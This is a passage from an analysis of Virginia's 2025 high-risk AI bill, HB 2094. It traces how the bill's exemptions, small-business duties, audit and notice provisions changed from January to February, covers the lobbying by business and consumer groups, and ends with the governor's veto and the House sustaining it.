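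Those numbers are very low, but they don't show that more than 370 employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have concluded that the law didn't cover their tools. An outsider can't tell these employers from the ones that ignored the law, which is the problem the study's title refers to. The study is therefore good evidence that compliance with a law designed this way is hard to check, but weaker evidence of how many employers abuse it.

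Compliance with HB 2094 would have been even harder for outsiders to check, because Virginia deployers would have had to make available only a summary of how they managed discrimination risks, not their impact assessments.

The bill required a company relying on an exemption in section 59.1-610 to prove that it qualified, and it required courts to interpret exemptions narrowly. The first requirement was in the original bill. The House committee added the second on January 27, in the same substitute that loosened the bank clause and added telehealth.

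These limits would have helped the Attorney General against, for example, a landlord who claimed to be only providing a service that the applicant had requested. They would have helped less with the four excluded tasks and nineteen technologies, because those were in the bill's definitions, not in section 59.1-610. The Attorney General would probably have had to prove that the Richmond software was high-risk, while a hospital would have had to prove its own exemption. Narrow construction would also have done little about the bank clause, because a judge can't strictly apply a condition that the legislature deleted. Neither limit would have mattered until the Attorney General had found the company and challenged it.

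EPIC's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) welcomed the veto, arguing that the loopholes would have made the bill "almost meaningless in practice". That is close to the truth for banking, insurance and much of health care, but less true for housing and hiring, where an ordinary landlord or employer had no industry exemption and would have had to rely on the bill's definitions to avoid coverage.

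### Small firms

The enrolled bill had no exemption based on size. Size mattered only as one factor in whether the Attorney General offered a company time to cure a violation. The introduced bill was slightly more lenient. It required each deployer's risk management program to be at least as strict as a recognized framework, but also "reasonable" given the deployer's size and complexity, the systems and data it used, and the cost of the program. The January 27 substitute dropped those considerations.

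Colorado's 2024 act exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees from the risk management program, the impact assessment and the public statement about their systems. To qualify, they could not train the system on their own data, had to keep to its disclosed uses, and had to make the developer's impact assessment available to consumers. HB 2094 would not have spared a Richmond landlord with 20 employees who used the screening software unmodified any of this paperwork, though the same landlord could have avoided most of it under Colorado's act.

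The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *House Bill 2094* (2025), a letter urging the governor to veto the bill, pointed out the omission by contrasting the bill with Virginia's consumer privacy law, which applies only to companies that handle personal data on at least 100,000 consumers a year, or on 25,000 if they make most of their revenue from selling such data. The Chamber also reported that 98% of small businesses use tools that are in some way AI-enabled, but that figure makes the bill sound much broader than it was. For example, the bill would have placed no obligations on a bakery for using a chatbot to write its advertisements.

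Virginia's governor made the same objection in his veto message, writing that the bill would be especially hard on "smaller firms and startups that lack large legal compliance departments". The message did not estimate the cost. An estimate of nearly $30 million in compliance costs for developers often appears beside it, which may be why some readers attribute the number to the governor. One National Law Review article credited the estimate to unnamed "industry analysts". Another gave it without a source, right after describing the governor's concerns.

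Adam Kovacevich, chief executive of Chamber of Progress, gave a much larger estimate in a Cardinal News op-ed, *Virginia leads the country in tech talent* (2025). He wrote that compliance could cost "Virginia's AI stakeholders" $290 million, with further costs for each model update. He did not explain the calculation there. The two figures may be compatible if the smaller one covers only developers and the larger one includes every company that uses their software. A misplaced decimal point could also explain the difference, since $29 million is "nearly $30 million".

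Neither number shows what a single small company would have paid. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, complained in *R Street Testimony in Opposition to VA HB 2094* that no state agency had studied the bill's wider economic effects. That complaint was fair, because the state's fiscal estimate covered only the cost of enforcement.

The critics were probably right that small companies would have faced a heavier burden relative to their size. Writing a risk management policy costs roughly the same whether a landlord screens 200 applicants or 20,000. A small landlord could have avoided the duties by having someone seriously consider each application, which is easier with fewer applicants. But a large bank had a good chance of being exempt because of its industry, unlike a small property company that wanted to keep its automatic refusals.

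## How the text changed between January and the final vote

Between January 7 and February 12, 2025, the legislature changed much more than HB 2094's exemptions. It removed two kinds of business and all prices from the bill's coverage, and it added duties that Maldonado's original bill lacked. A House committee had added some of the strictest of the deleted provisions on January 27, and they were gone by February 12.

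### The bill's path through the legislature

The first substitute, or replacement text, came from the House Committee on Communications, Technology and Innovation. According to the Virginia Public Access Project's bill history, *HB2094*, a subcommittee backed it 6–4 on January 27, and the full committee backed it 12–10 the same day. The Appropriations Committee, which reviews spending, then proposed its own substitute on January 31, also by a 12–10 vote.

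A committee's substitute is only a proposal until the full chamber adopts it, and the House could adopt only one of the two. On February 3 it rejected the first so that it could adopt the second, which was the later text. The rejection was not a defeat for Maldonado, whose floor amendments the House accepted the same day. The House passed the bill 51–47 on February 4, the last day a bill could leave the chamber where it had started, according to MultiState's *Virginia Moves Legislative Framework for High-Risk AI Systems* (2025).

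The Senate Committee on General Laws and Technology approved another substitute 9–3, with three abstentions, on February 12, and the Senate's finance committee approved the bill 9–4 two days later. The full Senate passed it 21–19 on February 19. (The 39–0 vote that VPAP lists for February 17 only dispensed with a formal reading.) The House accepted the Senate's version 52–46 on February 20.

The enrolled bill kept the wording of the February 12 draft, so the last column of this table covers both.

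| | January 7 | January 27 | February 12 and enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses with duties | developers, deployers, integrators, distributors | developers, deployers, integrators | developers, deployers |
| Decisions covered | "provision or denial", "cost or terms" | "provision or denial" | "provision or denial" |
| Developer's duty of care | none | all known or reasonably foreseeable discrimination risks | only such risks from "intended and contracted uses" |
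| Deployer's presumption of care | follow the deployer rules | follow the rules, plus an outside audit of the system | follow the rules |
| Telling a consumer the decision | no deadline | "within three business days" | "without undue delay" |
| Explanation and appeal | any adverse decision | any adverse decision | only if based on data the consumer did not directly provide |
| Public web page about the system | none | logic, data and impact assessment results | none |
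| Labeling of synthetic content | high-risk systems | generative systems | high-risk generative systems |
| Ordinary penalty | up to $1,000 | up to $1,000 | up to $1,000 |
| Willful penalty | $1,000 to $10,000 | $1,000 to $10,000 | $1,000 to $10,000 |

### The first rewrite

The bill's January 7 text regulated distributors, which sell AI systems they did not build, and integrators, which build an AI system into a software product and sell the product. A distributor had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. If it had reason to think that a system broke any of the bill's rules, it had to withdraw, disable or recall the system "immediately" and inform the developer. An online store that resold the Richmond landlord's screening software would have had to stop selling it once it learned that the vendor's paperwork was incomplete. The House committee removed distributors from the bill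 on January 27. That was probably sensible, since a reseller seldom knows how a system works or how landlords use it.

The original bill required reasonable care from distributors and deployers but not from developers, who mainly had to supply documentation. The Virginia General Assembly's January 27 substitute gave developers the same duty of care as deployers. By February 12, the developers' duty covered only a system's intended and contracted uses. If an employer had used the Richmond vendor's tenant-screening software to pick job applicants, the vendor would have had no duty under the bill to guard against discrimination in hiring.

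The most damaging cut for consumers in this round was the deletion of "the cost or terms of". The January 7 text would have covered an online lender that approved everyone but used software to set much higher interest rates for some borrowers, while the January 27 text generally would not have.

The committee also added marital status to the list of consequential decisions. The bill did not apply to governments, and private companies are unlikely to use software to grant or deny marital status, so this change would have had little effect.

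A more useful change added an item to the impact assessment that would have required deployers to analyze a system's "validity and reliability", meaning whether it measures what it is supposed to measure and does so consistently. The landlord would have had to ask whether applicants who score below 60 really make worse tenants. Consumer Reports gave senators examples of what can happen when nobody checks. One résumé-screening program used having played high school lacrosse and being named Jared as its two best predictors of job performance. A sepsis-prediction algorithm sold to hospitals across the country was only slightly better than flipping a coin. The new item did not require a system to meet any standard of accuracy, but a landlord with a worthless score would have had to write that down or leave a misleading record that the Attorney General could find.

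The timing of the assessment became stricter too. Under the original bill, a deployer had 90 days after a significant update became available to assess it, so a landlord could have used the new version to refuse applicants for three months before assessing it. The January 27 text required the assessment before the update became available. That made little sense for a landlord, who doesn't control when a vendor releases software. The February 12 draft instead required the assessment before the landlord used the update to make a consequential decision. But that draft also dropped the definition of "significant update", so companies would have had to guess which updates counted.

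The committee also made two smaller changes affecting lawsuits. It added the clause that preserved claims under existing law, and it deleted a sentence that had spared the Attorney General from proving damages, though courts would probably not have required that proof for an injunction or a civil penalty.

### Three requirements that lasted at most 16 days

The January 27 substitute added a requirement for deployers to earn a presumption of reasonable care. In addition to the deployer following the bill's procedures, an independent third party would have had to complete "bias and governance audits" of the system. The developer would have hired the auditor from a list of qualified auditors published by the Attorney General.

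The audit was optional, so a landlord whose vendor refused to pay for one would have lost only the presumption. The landlord's presumption depended on a contract that the landlord had no part in, although the developer could earn its own without an audit. Landlords would have had a reason to prefer vendors with audited products, which may have been the intent. But the Attorney General's first list was not due until July 1, 2026, the day the law was to take effect, so no deployer could have had the presumption at the start unless the office had published the list early.

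Even so, the condition would have had an outsider examine the software before anyone complained about it, and nothing in the enrolled bill did that. The condition had been removed by February 12, and probably before the House vote. The Consumer Reports letter of February 11, which addressed the version the House had passed, described the presumption as a reward for meeting "largely procedural and documentation requirements" and did not mention audits. Consumer Reports wanted compulsory testing, so it would probably have mentioned audits if the bill had still included them.

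The second short-lived requirement was a public web page where the deployer would have had to explain the system's logic in plain language, list the type and source of the data it used, and give the results of the latest impact assessment. Researchers like those who checked employers in New York could have learned a great deal from these pages. But the duty was part of the notice for consumers who interact with a system, so many landlords might not have had to publish anything. The substitute also let deployers withhold trade secrets and "other confidential or proprietary information", so they might have left out much of the explanation of the logic.

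The February 12 draft removed the page but kept other details that the House committee had added to the notice, including which personal characteristics the system measures, how it measures them and why they are relevant to the decision. The enrolled bill therefore required a fuller notice than Maldonado's original had.

The third requirement, to tell a consumer the outcome within three business days, was changed to "without undue delay". That standard would have been harder to enforce, because the Attorney General would have had to argue about what caused each delay. But the fixed deadline applied to approvals as well as refusals, and a small landlord who told an applicant on the fourth business day would have violated the bill without doing much harm.

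### Other changes by February 12

The first House committee kept the provisions on integrators but changed them. The January 27 text treated integrators as developers of any substantial modifications they made and required them, from September 1, 2026, to pass on the original developer's documentation. MultiState reported in the week of the House vote that references to integrators had been removed, so either the Appropriations substitute or Maldonado's floor amendments removed them. This may have made less difference than it seems, because a company that builds a scoring model into tenant-screening software has arguably developed a high-risk system itself and would then have had a developer's duties. If a court had disagreed, the integrator might not have had to pass the model's documentation on to the landlord.

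The remaining changes came between the January 27 substitute and the Virginia General Assembly's February 12 draft. The change that would have affected the most people limited explanations, corrections and appeals to adverse decisions based on data the consumer had not directly provided. For example, an employer whose software rejected someone based on a résumé and a recorded interview would have owed no explanation. The Senate committee probably made this change. Consumer Reports had complained the day before about a different limit on appeals, and it would surely have objected to this one if it had already been in the bill.

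The documentation that developers had to provide about training data shrank in two steps. The original bill required a description of how the developer governed its training data and examined the sources for bias. The January 27 text required only a "high level summary" of how the developer had evaluated data sources for bias, and the February 12 draft dropped that requirement too. The Richmond vendor would still have had to disclose known discrimination risks, but it would not specifically have had to explain where its eviction records came from, even though a landlord might have needed to know that to understand the risks.

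A related phrase, "disparate impact testing", was removed at the same time. The January 27 text had required deployers to keep the raw data from such testing, while the final version referred to data used to evaluate "performance and known limitations". A company that had chosen to test for disparate impact could have argued under the later wording that those results weren't about performance.

In the original bill, the duty to label synthetic content covered only high-risk systems that generate it. The House committee extended the duty to developers of generative AI systems in general, which would have brought in ordinary image generators, although the clause still referred to the outputs of "such high-risk" systems. The February 12 draft limited the duty to high-risk systems again. Few image generators are used to decide who gets a job or an apartment, so the duty would rarely have applied.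 It also became easier to meet, because the label could be one that consumers needed "industry-standard tools" to detect.

At least one late change worked against companies, by closing a gap in the definition of a developer. The two January texts defined a developer as someone whose system was provided "to consumers". The Richmond vendor sells to landlords, who are not consumers because they act in a commercial context. Read literally, the definition excluded the companies that the developer rules were written for, and the February 12 draft fixed this by adding "deployers". A court might have reached the same result without the fix, since the rules made no sense otherwise, but the Attorney General would have had to litigate the question first.

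The February 12 version also narrowed an exception for customization. The January 27 text let a deployer adjust a system for legitimate business reasons without taking on a developer's documentation duties. A landlord who set a system to count old evictions double could have used the exception even if the change increased the risk of discrimination. The February 12 version limited the exception to customization that did not materially change that risk.

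Companies gained a broader defense for violations they found themselves. Both January texts had required them to find the violation by red-teaming, and the draft added "or other method".

### Support and opposition

Maldonado's floor amendments are the only changes that the VPAP history credits to a named lawmaker, and it is mostly unclear who asked for the rest. Business groups had pressed for changes from the start. On January 27, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called Maldonado's goal "laudable" but urged the House subcommittee not to pass the bill as drafted, partly because it would add to a patchwork of state AI laws, an objection that no amendment to a Virginia bill could have met. The payments companies' association failed to get financial services removed from the list of consequential decisions, but the exemption for banks' service providers in the February 12 draft might have helped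 some of its members.

Maldonado told the Senate committee that day that every stakeholder had got something and missed something, which is roughly accurate for the whole process. Verizon and the Broadband Association of Virginia supported the result. Consumer groups gained less in the last two weeks, when the bill lost the audit, the public page and most of the right to an explanation without conditions on data. Their best gain in the February 12 draft was a tighter rule on secrecy, which let companies withhold confidential information from customers only if state or federal law protected it. This partly met one of Consumer Reports' complaints.

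Consumer advocates remained opposed to the bill. EPIC's *H.B. 2094, Virginia High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), a February 16 letter to senators sent with the Consumer Federation of America, asked for eight changes, but the Senate made none of them. Pluribus News' *Consumer, labor advocates flag Virginia AI bill* reported that the Center for Democracy and Technology and two disability rights groups had also warned of "numerous loopholes and exemptions". The bill still passed, and its margin in the House grew from four votes to six after the Senate's changes.

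### The veto

The narrow votes left the bill dependent on Governor Youngkin. In early February, MultiState noted that he had spoken of AI's "inherent risks that we must tackle head-on" but had not supported regulation this extensive. The bill reached him on March 11, and he vetoed it on March 24, the last day he could act.

In his veto message, *HB2094VG* (2025), the Governor of Virginia objected to the burden on small firms and to the bill's "rigid framework," which he said did not account for how quickly the AI industry changes. He predicted that the bill would harm job creation, business investment and the availability of new technology. The charge of rigidity fits the January 27 text better than the one he received. Legislators had already replaced the three-day deadline with a flexible standard, and deployers could choose among several risk management frameworks, always in their latest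 versions. But he also argued that government should enable innovators and not put "onerous burdens" on business owners, so he would probably have vetoed any version that kept compulsory risk programs and impact assessments.

Overriding a veto in Virginia takes two-thirds of the members present in each chamber. If the same 98 delegates had voted as they did on February 20, supporters would have had 52 of the 66 votes they needed. The House sustained the veto on April 2.
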